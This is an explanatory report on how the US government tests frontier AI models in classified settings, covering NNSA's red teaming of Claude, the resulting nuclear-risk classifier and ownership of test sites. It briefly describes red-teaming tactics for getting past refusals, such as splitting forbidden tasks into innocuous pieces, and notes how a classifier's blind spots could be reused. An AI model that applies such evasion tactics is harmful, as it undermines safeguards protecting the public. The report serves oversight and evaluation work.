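# Classified and secure government facilities for testing frontier AI models

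## What classified testing of an AI model involves

In classified testing, people with security clearances test an AI model in rooms and on computers that a government has approved for handling secrets. Governments do this to learn whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could help someone do things like build a nuclear weapon or break into well-defended computers. In the best-documented case, US nuclear weapons specialists began testing Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in April 2024.

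Three US agencies are central to this testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence, makes and breaks codes, and works on the security of government computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main contact with AI companies about testing.

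CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which other agencies take part in testing. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 included the Department of Defense with the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

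The names changed again in autumn 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In a release of 20 October, the NSA (2026) called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and its own AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December. CAISI signed its testing agreements under the older name, which is still the more familiar one.

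### Models and tests

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. To run the model, a computer converts a prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights, and converts the result back into text. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can therefore run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The copy includes only some of the model's safeguards. Training builds some refusals into the weights, but further training can weaken them. The filters that screen prompts and answers are separate software on the developer's servers, and a thief has no reason to install them.

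An evaluation tests what a model can do, usually through a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that testers can compare models. Red teaming is a less structured process in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour or information out of the model, changing their approach as they go. For example, they might rephrase a question the model refused, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or follow up on a partial answer. Other studies measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve. NIST is accepting public comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 2027.

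When a model refuses to answer a question about explosives, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered. Testers can reduce this problem by using a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also support testing in classified environments.

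### How the United States keeps secrets

Executive Order 13526 governs most US secrets, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the system (ISOO, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). The order sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and nothing may stay classified indefinitely under the order.

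Nuclear weapons information is classified under a separate system, established by the Atomic Energy Act, which operates outside the executive order, as FAS's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains. The legal category is called Restricted Data. The federal regulation in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (in practice plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has formally declassified or moved to another category.

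New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified from the moment it exists, until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides its status. The regulation also forbids automatic declassification. Documents that contain Restricted Data still carry one of the three usual classification levels, according to the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010), so "Secret" and "Restricted Data" often appear on the same page.

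A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. Executive Order 13526 also requires the person to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to need the particular information for their work, a condition called need to know. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself entitle an NSA analyst to read about warheads.

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building approved for handling the most closely held intelligence. Its construction and entry rules are meant to prevent eavesdropping, and visitors usually leave their phones outside.

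Accreditation is the official decision that a room or computer system may handle classified information. It applies only to a particular room or system and particular kinds of classified information, so a new AI server needs its own approval even in an accredited room. Getting that approval takes time.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so staff have to bring in software and data by controlled means, such as a checked disk. A model on this network cannot search the web or use the developer's servers, and the developer's engineers cannot log in remotely to repair it.

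### Four reasons to test in secret

Testing this way is slower and more expensive, but there are four reasons to do it. One or more may apply to a given test.

Test questions can themselves reveal secrets. If a weapons specialist asks a model how to overcome a particular difficulty with a component, anyone who sees the question learns that the difficulty exists and that a specialist considers it worth asking about. A few hundred such questions, each harmless alone, could together show which steps the government thinks are hard. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items when together they reveal a connection that none reveals separately. The regulation on Restricted Data also has provisions on compilation.

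The correct answers may also be secret, most clearly for nuclear weapons. Suppose a developer shows a model's detailed answer about the design of a weapon component to a university physicist who has no clearance. The physicist can check the arithmetic, look up the properties of the materials and spot anything that contradicts basic physics, but cannot fully grade the answer, because much of what the weapons laboratories learned from decades of calculation and experiment has never been public. If the model gives a figure that is not in the open literature, the physicist cannot tell whether it is correct, nearly correct or made up. Nor can the physicist tell whether an odd design choice is a mistake or the detail on which the design depends. A cleared colleague might know at once but could not say so in an open meeting, because confirming a correct figure would disclose it.

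A grader who lacks the answer key may flag fluent nonsense as dangerous, or may approve a reply that a weapon designer would find alarming.

Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The definition of Restricted Data has no such limit, and the regulation provides for data that private persons in the United States generate without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide, in writing, whether such data are Restricted Data. A company whose model answered a question about nuclear weapons accurately and in detail might therefore have Restricted Data in its server logs.

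Test results are sensitive even when every question and answer is public, because a full report could show an attacker which model to use, for which step of an attack, and which prompts got past the refusals. A foreign government could learn what American officials regard as dangerous and how well they can detect it. Officials may sometimes withhold results even from the company that built the model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Officials share its results with developers "as appropriate", so developers might not learn how their models did (Breaking Defense, 2026).

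Finally, the weights are worth stealing. The NSA founded its AI centre in 2023 after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to the announcement quoted by Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center*. Losing a reduced-safeguard model is particularly bad because the thief doesn't have to remove the refusals. The risk of theft is a reason for strong security more than for classification, because weights that a company made for itself and keeps to itself fall outside Executive Order 13526. A classified environment is appealing because it is hard to break into, but every copy placed in one is another copy to guard.

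The facilities testers need depend on what must be kept secret. If the questions are secret, testers need an accredited computer to enter them. If only the answer key is secret, they can put innocuous questions to the model on an ordinary computer and have cleared experts grade the transcripts in a SCIF. A reply containing Restricted Data would still be a problem wherever it appeared. If only the results are sensitive, secure storage for the report may be enough.

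### Tests that need no classification

Much testing involves none of these secrets. Anyone can measure how well a model writes software, solves mathematics problems, finds flaws that have already been published, answers questions from biology textbooks or resists attempts to talk it out of its refusals. Even on nuclear subjects, testers can ask about reactor physics or the published history of weapons programmes and check the answers against public sources.

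CAISI's task, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Several of its published assessments concern Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NIST lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that June. Testers don't need to protect the weights of such models from theft, but they would still have to keep any classified questions about them secret.

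Testers can also use proxies, which are public problems that require similar skills to the secret ones. A model that does badly on the proxies would probably not help much with the secret problems. Good results are harder to interpret, because general competence in nuclear engineering does not show that a model knows the particular facts a weapon builder lacks. Someone with a clearance then has to check whether the model knows them.

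### Three ways to reach the model

The simplest method is to send prompts over a network to the model running on the developer's own servers. Nobody has to move the weights or find spare chips, and the tester can try the newest version on the day it is ready. But the prompts leave government control, and the developer may be able to read them. Unless the government has accredited the developer's system, testers have to keep to unclassified questions and make sure their follow-up questions don't reveal which answers were right.

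Testers can run a copy of the model in a government environment, where they can ask it anything because the questions and answers stay inside. The developer delivers the weights, and staff install them, for example, on a national laboratory's machines or in a classified cloud region, which is a set of company data centres cut off from the company's public cloud and accredited for government secrets. The developer has to trust the government with its most valuable property, and the site needs software that works without a connection to the developer, as well as enough chips. The copy can also fall out of date while the developer continues training, so the testers may examine a slightly different model from the one the public will get.

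A government can also send cleared specialists to the developer, where they work alongside its engineers and judge the model's replies against what they know. They can see unreleased versions early and ask the people who trained the model why it behaves as it does. However, they cannot treat the developer's office as a SCIF, because their clearances do not extend to the room, the laptops or the engineers. Unless the premises include an accredited space, the prompts and conversation must remain unclassified, and the specialists must record their actual conclusions elsewhere.

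### Testing a model and using one

Government agencies also use AI models on classified networks for ordinary work such as summarising intelligence reports, translating documents and writing code. News of a model "going classified" often means only this. The work may run on the same machines that testers use, but its purpose is different. Analysts want a reliable tool that keeps secrets and behaves as expected, while testers want to find out what the model could do for an enemy, often with its safeguards removed. Analysts can therefore use a model in a SCIF for years without anyone testing its knowledge of weapons.

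The NSA is involved both in the safe use of AI and in the separate job of judging how dangerous a company's unreleased model would be in a hacker's hands. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, the centre promotes the secure development and adoption of AI within the defence industry and national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. This is mostly a matter of safe use. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June 2026 policy under which the agency's director is also the national manager for those systems.

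Procurement checks fall between the two. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. Buyers mainly want to know whether a product is suitable for office work, so a model could easily pass such a check and still be useful to someone designing a bomb.

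## The National Nuclear Security Administration's tests of Claude

NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, a month after Anthropic released it. They were looking for ways someone could get the model to help with nuclear weapons or other harmful uses of nuclear technology. Axios made the work public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot programme was due to run until February 2025 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

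Claude 3 Sonnet was therefore already on sale when NNSA began testing it, and the public had been using 3.5 Sonnet for months while the pilot continued. The specialists' findings could shape later safeguards, but they came too late to delay Claude 3 Sonnet's launch. Separate agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in August 2024, covered testing before release.

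Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Anthropic's other accounts date it to April. The two sides probably made the agreement in February, and the testers got access in April.

Anthropic told Axios that it believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to WIRED, the Energy Department was already using Amazon's Top Secret cloud when the work began, so presumably no one had to build and accredit a new site. NNSA has since launched another Amazon cloud, for Secret information and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026), but it has no known link to the Claude tests.

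NNSA had been testing Claude for six months when President Biden issued a memorandum in October 2024 calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. Axios asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, and this one did. Anthropic described its work with NNSA as ongoing in August 2025 and again in February 2026, in the Opus 4.6 system card.

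### What is public and what is secret

NNSA staff red teamed Claude models in a secure environment for about a year before turning to countermeasures, and they examined both nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic has named Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as test subjects. The public record is vaguer for later models. The Opus 4.6 card describes a continuing partnership to evaluate "our AI models" but does not state whether or when NNSA tested Opus 4.6 itself.

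The results are secret. Anthropic does not publish them and may not know much about them, because NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect nuclear information. Anthropic also has no results of its own to compare them with, since it relies on NNSA and runs no internal evaluations of nuclear or radiological risk.

The same document gives the nuclear tests a single paragraph but covers biology in more detail. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on a long task involving the influenza virus, where a score above 0.8 would have counted as evidence of dangerous ability, and two earlier Claude models did slightly better. Readers who disagree with Anthropic's conclusions about biology can use these numbers to dispute them.

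Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said how many people took part, how many prompts they tried, how they graded the replies or what result would have made them recommend holding a model back. It is also unclear whether NNSA had a reduced-safeguard model like those Anthropic uses in its own evaluations when refusals interfere. Axios described the aim as making sure that Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information, which is weak evidence that NNSA tested the ordinary version.

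Because of these gaps, nobody outside the partnership can check Anthropic's judgement of its models' nuclear weapons risk. Under the policy it used when it released Opus 4.6, the company asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, and Anthropic judged that its models fell short of it.

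### The nuclear classifier

The most visible product of the partnership is a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and published an account of how the partners built it.

NNSA began by writing a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. It based the list on what its staff had learned from a year of red teaming, and wrote it at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic. The indicators are not public. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.

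Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts instead of having weapons experts mark its results on real conversations, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA could not share classified examples. Anthropic wrote that reconciling the needs of a security agency and a private company was harder than any technical part of the project. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300.

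Each prompt had an expected label of harmful or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

That procedure leaves some doubt about the published scores. A classifier tuned repeatedly to do well on one set of prompts will usually do worse on new ones, so the standard precaution is to keep some prompts aside for a final test. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic calls the testing preliminary and doesn't make clear whether the final figures came from fresh prompts.

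### How a classified test can produce an unclassified tool

A classifier of this kind needs to recognise questions but does not need the answers to them. Suppose one step in building a weapon is much harder than the open literature suggests. The solution is secret, and the exact nature of the difficulty may be too. NNSA could still tell Anthropic to watch for detailed questions about the broad subject that includes that step, especially from someone who also asks about obtaining materials or avoiding detection.

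The government has long written such lists. The publicly available *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* helps officials identify documents that may contain nuclear secrets so they can send them to a qualified reviewer.

Each label NNSA checked also revealed very little. When an official confirms that a prompt is harmful, Anthropic learns one fact about where the boundary lies. But a few hundred such facts could together reveal much more, which is the compilation problem again, so NNSA would have had to consider the whole set when choosing its examples and corrections.

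This arrangement probably makes the tool less accurate where accuracy matters most. If a phrase is alarming only to someone who knows a secret, listing it would hint at the secret, so NNSA may have had to leave out the most useful indicators or make them vaguer. Outsiders can't tell how much this weakened the tool. Publishing the list would not be a good way to find out, because it would also show people how to word their questions to avoid detection.

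### What the 96% measures

Anthropic reported that the classifier correctly labelled 96.2% of all the test prompts, harmful and benign together, which press reports gave as 96% accuracy. The company also reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

Anthropic did not give the counts behind these percentages, but they can be worked out approximately. With no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. Those mistakes made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If Anthropic scored all of the "more than 300" prompts once each, the smallest test that fits has 12 misses:

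| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 218 | 97 | 315 |

The detection rate is 218 out of 230, or 94.8%, and the false-alarm rate is 0 out of 85. The accuracy is 303 out of 315, or 96.2%, counting the 218 correct flags and the 85 unflagged benign prompts. The table is only a reconstruction, because a test of about 340 prompts with 13 misses would also fit the percentages.

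Accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts had been benign, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. On real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate.

The classifier missed roughly one in 19 harmful prompts. That is a respectable result for one layer of defence, and a person working on a weapon would probably have to ask many questions, giving the classifier several chances to catch them. But the misses may not be random, and someone who found a style of question that the classifier overlooked could keep using it.

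Zero false positives on 85 benign prompts does not rule out a 1% false positive rate, because a classifier with that rate would still have about a 43% chance of flagging none of them. A 1% rate would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in a hundred would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same problem.

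By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other defences. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic hasn't published a false-alarm rate for this traffic.

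Anthropic has not published a case of the classifier catching a real would-be weapon builder. In its example of a success, the classifier flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because the red teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind, but they were still only imitating an attacker.

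### The dispute over its value

Critics interviewed by WIRED doubted that chatbots matter much to bomb-making, and they doubted that secret tests prove much.

The case for the first doubt is strong for individuals and small groups. The basic physics of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, and much of it is in libraries. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are extremely hard to get, and a chatbot can't supply them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. If a student could do that then, it is hard to see how Claude would make much difference.

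But the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute. Officials evidently thought that public facts, combined in the right way, could be worth keeping secret. Language models are good at combining public facts, and they can do it for someone with less patience than Phillips.

The concern extends beyond lone amateurs to states. A state with a nuclear programme may already have the material for a weapon, or the means to produce it, but be held up by engineering. Help with a difficult step could save such a programme time, even if it would be useless to a terrorist without uranium. Anthropic's higher threshold was about programmes of this kind. Radiological attacks are a separate concern because they need no nuclear explosion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, includes attacks on sites that process nuclear or radioactive materials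 among its concerns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

This reply supports testing models more than it supports the classifier. A government weapons programme could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier would not screen the conversation. The classifier seems better suited to catching careless or inexperienced users, who are also the least likely to obtain the material.

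The second doubt is harder to answer. If Claude failed to give NNSA's testers anything dangerous, that may be because nobody had trained it on nuclear secrets, in which case the result is little evidence of how good the tests or the safeguards were. The more interesting possibility is that a model could work out something secret from public science. Testing for that takes skilled questioners and plenty of time, and the published record doesn't show how much of either NNSA devoted to it. A result from 2024 is also very weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

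NNSA and Anthropic say that only the government has the knowledge to run such tests. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for the work and called testing a national security imperative. That is a good reason to let NNSA do the grading and to keep the questions and answers secret, but it doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. Publishing a list of the models tested, with the dates and whether their safeguards were on, would not help anyone build a bomb.

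One of NNSA's weapons laboratories was also a customer of Anthropic, whose models NNSA was judging, so both parties had interests in the relationship beyond the tests. In July 2025, a month before the classifier appeared, Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* that it was making Claude available to about 10,000 people at Livermore. There is no evidence that this affected the tests, but outsiders can't check because the results are secret.

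Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum so that they could build similar classifiers with NNSA. That could make the work more valuable, since a user blocked by one chatbot can try another. The Forum releases material on nuclear risks only after experts have reviewed it, to avoid spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to see progress there.

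### After the break with the government in 2026

No public record shows whether NNSA went on testing Claude after the US government turned against Anthropic in early 2026.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for weapons that fire without human involvement or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and set a deadline of Friday 27 February. About an hour before it expired, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

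The formal designation, dated 4 March, barred the Defense Department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It did not apply directly to NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, but Trump's order to all agencies did.

The designation could still have caused trouble indirectly. Hegseth had declared on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have covered Amazon, a large military supplier, and many of the contractors that run government laboratories. The formal designation was narrower, but the Associated Press report *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) still called it unprecedented and said it could force other government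 contractors to drop Claude.

The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services said on 2 March that they had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The Energy Department was more guarded, with an NNSA spokesperson telling Salem that it was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", presumably including the testing agreement. The outcome of the review is not public.

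An agency can stop using a product but continue testing it, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to examine its models. But NNSA needed Anthropic to supply new models and help set them up, and officials may have been reluctant to continue a partnership that the president had told them to end.

In its next *System Card* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that outside groups "including government organizations" had tested the model for several kinds of risk, including nuclear. It did not specify which organisation tested for which risk, so NNSA may or may not have done the nuclear tests. The contents page lists no nuclear section like the one in the Opus 4.6 card. That isn't good evidence that the tests had stopped, because Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy in February and reorganised the card around chemical and biological weapons,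 cyberattacks and the model's own behaviour.

Some parts of the government kept working with Anthropic's models. In June an official said that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government computer systems during a testing exercise (WGAU, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The same week, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to a newer version. Agencies were evidently not all following the same rule, so what happened at the NSA doesn't show what NNSA did.

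The courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designation and a parallel one made under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In early September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the company was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November.

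Both cases were about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Neither required the Energy Department to test Claude, and even if Anthropic had won completely, NNSA would still have decided whether to test the model. NNSA does not appear to have announced an end to the tests or a new round of them.

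## Who owns and runs the test sites

A test site often has no single owner. The building, computers, model weights and test material can each belong to a different party, and any of those parties can delay a test. NNSA's tests of Claude, for example, apparently ran on Amazon's computers, with Anthropic's weights and the government's questions.

The building's owner decides who comes in, subject to the government's rules if people do classified work there. The computers can belong to someone else, because an agency can rent machines in a company's data centre or let a company install its own on government property. The developer normally still owns the model's weights after delivering a copy. In a classified test, the government controls nearly all of the test material, which includes the questions, answer keys, transcripts and results.

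The organisation that runs a site may own none of these things, as at the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories

NNSA's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have always been government-owned and contractor-operated. According to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the government decides what it needs, pays for the work and owns the facilities, while a contractor runs them. One purpose of this arrangement is to give the government the management skills and knowledge of industry and universities.

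NNSA usually holds a competition for each laboratory and signs a management and operating contract with the winner. The contractor employs the staff and runs the site from day to day. NNSA reimburses the contractor's costs, rates its performance and pays it a fee that depends partly on the rating.

Triad National Security has run Los Alamos since 2018. The University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, formed Triad, according to NNSA's award notice (2018). Triad's contract runs until October 2028, according to Govly's *Definitive Contract #89233218CNA000001*. Lawrence Livermore National Security, a consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, runs Livermore. National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary, has run Sandia since 2017.

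Los Alamos had more than 10,000 workers at the time of the 2018 award, and Exchange Monitor reported that the vast majority worked for the operator. A weapons scientist who tests a model there is therefore probably a contractor's employee with a government clearance. The same contractor can also help run several sites. The University of California's *UC National Laboratories* page lists Los Alamos, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, so the university helps run three of the ten laboratories that NIST named as founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce.

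The government generally owns the computers at these laboratories too. When OpenAI supplied a model to Los Alamos, it provided only the weights, and the government already had the building and the supercomputer.

NNSA can replace an operator, but slowly. The previous Los Alamos contract could have been extended to 2026, but after three years of unsatisfactory ratings NNSA decided to let it expire in 2017, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract*. The laboratory's lapses included mishandling nuclear waste, which led to a long shutdown of the government's underground waste repository. NNSA still had to keep the old operator for another year because it was busy choosing a new one for Sandia. The University of California, which had led the old team, was also part of the new one.

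### An agency's own compound

The NSA has its headquarters at Fort Meade, an Army post in Maryland. The government controls the land and the agency itself runs the compound, so the director would not have to negotiate with a laboratory contractor before having a model tested.

The computers in a government compound may belong to a company. Amazon built its first Top Secret cloud region as an "on-premises environment" for the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). "On-premises" usually means on the customer's site, so Amazon's machines probably stood on government property. The NSA later awarded Amazon a separate cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and confirmed the award in 2022 after Microsoft protested. Neither arrangement shows which computers the NSA uses to test AI models.

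The NSA also has no model weights of its own. It can provide a guarded room and expert hackers, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

### Classified cloud regions owned by companies

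Amazon has run commercial clouds for classified work the longest. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened a Top Secret region in 2014, which AWS describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. That region came out of a 2013 contract with the intelligence agencies, with a reported value of $600 million according to AWSInsider. AWS added a Secret region in 2017 and later a second Top Secret region.

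The AWS Top Secret cloud now serves the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies, research centres and some private companies. AWS promises complete physical and network isolation and round-the-clock support from US citizens with security clearances. The cloud is accredited under the intelligence agencies' rules for approving computer systems. These rules give the government a say over security but not ownership, and Amazon employees still do much of the work inside. Amazon's recruitment page *Security on a global scale* describes a team that develops and deploys tools on the air-gapped networks.

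Microsoft, Google and Oracle compete with Amazon for this work. In December 2022 the Defense Department put all four companies on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that covers every level of classification. Microsoft sells separate Secret and Top Secret versions of Azure, its cloud service, and Oracle offers isolated regions for defence and intelligence customers. Google sells an air-gapped system that can run in a customer's own data centre, where again one organisation owns the building and another supplies the cloud.

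A company that runs a classified cloud does not necessarily host AI tests on it. Each cloud region also has a limit on how highly classified its data can be. Amazon's Secret region, for example, is authorised only for data up to the Secret level, according to AWS.

### The developer's own premises

When government specialists visit a developer, they bring their expertise and perhaps their questions. The company provides everything else, though the computers may belong to a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on machines from Amazon and Google.

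A developer can create a space for classified work on its premises. The government must approve both the company and the room, and officials check whether foreign owners could influence the business.

The government also has an interest in sites that it neither owns nor accredits, though protecting a site does not give an agency the right to run tests there. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president told agencies in a June memo to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

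The usual owners at each site are:

| Site | Building | Computers | Weights | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Government, with a contractor running it | Usually government | Developer | Government |
| Agency compound | Government | Government, or a cloud company with machines on site | Developer | Government |
| Classified cloud region | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company | Developer, with a copy on the cloud company's machines | Government |
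| Developer's premises | Developer or its landlord | Developer or its cloud supplier | Developer | Government, except for the company's own tests |

Open-weight models are the main exception in the weights column, because their developers have much less control over testing.

### What ownership decides

The owner of the computers usually decides whose work goes first. At a weapons laboratory this is ultimately NNSA, which could put an AI test ahead of a weapons simulation but would have to explain the delay to the simulation's users. In a company's cloud, an agency gets the capacity it has reserved. An isolated region that runs short of AI chips can't borrow them from the public cloud. Amazon advertises hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes for cloud computing in general, not specifically for isolated regions.

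Developers have most of the power to cut off access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the June executive order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A company can therefore decline to hand over its next model, or end a test on its own servers by closing an account. It has less control over a copy inside an air-gapped laboratory, where it would have to rely on a contract requiring the laboratory to delete the weights.

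Either the cloud owner or the government can stop a test, the owner by withdrawing its machines and the government by withdrawing permission. The president's order to stop using Anthropic's products did not depend on ownership.

Inspection is harder to arrange because each party has information it must keep from the others. NNSA and its contractor can inspect a computer at Los Alamos, but the developer's engineers need permission to enter the room and may not be allowed to see the screen. At the developer's premises, the developer can examine the machines freely, while government visitors see only what it chooses to show them. In a classified cloud region, the cloud company's cleared staff maintain the equipment, and the agency relies on accreditation reviews, logs and whatever inspection rights it negotiated. A developer may have to accept a certificate as proof that a cloud company has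 erased its model weights.

NNSA pays for the Los Alamos contract from its weapons budget, according to ProPublica. Govly gives the contract a ceiling of about $48 billion, but that covers running the whole laboratory for a decade and doesn't indicate what testing AI costs. Agencies generally pay a cloud company for the capacity they use or reserve. When testing takes place on a developer's premises, the developer can cover the cost, which is convenient for a small testing agency but lets the company decide how much computing the testers get.

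Liability for a leak depends on what leaked. If government secrets leak, the Energy Department can fine the contractor responsible. In 2007 it proposed penalties of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for the new operator of Los Alamos, after a subcontractor's employee took classified documents home. The current Los Alamos contract, published by the department, has separate clauses on indemnifying employees and on work at other sites. Both could matter if laboratory staff caused a leak while visiting a developer.

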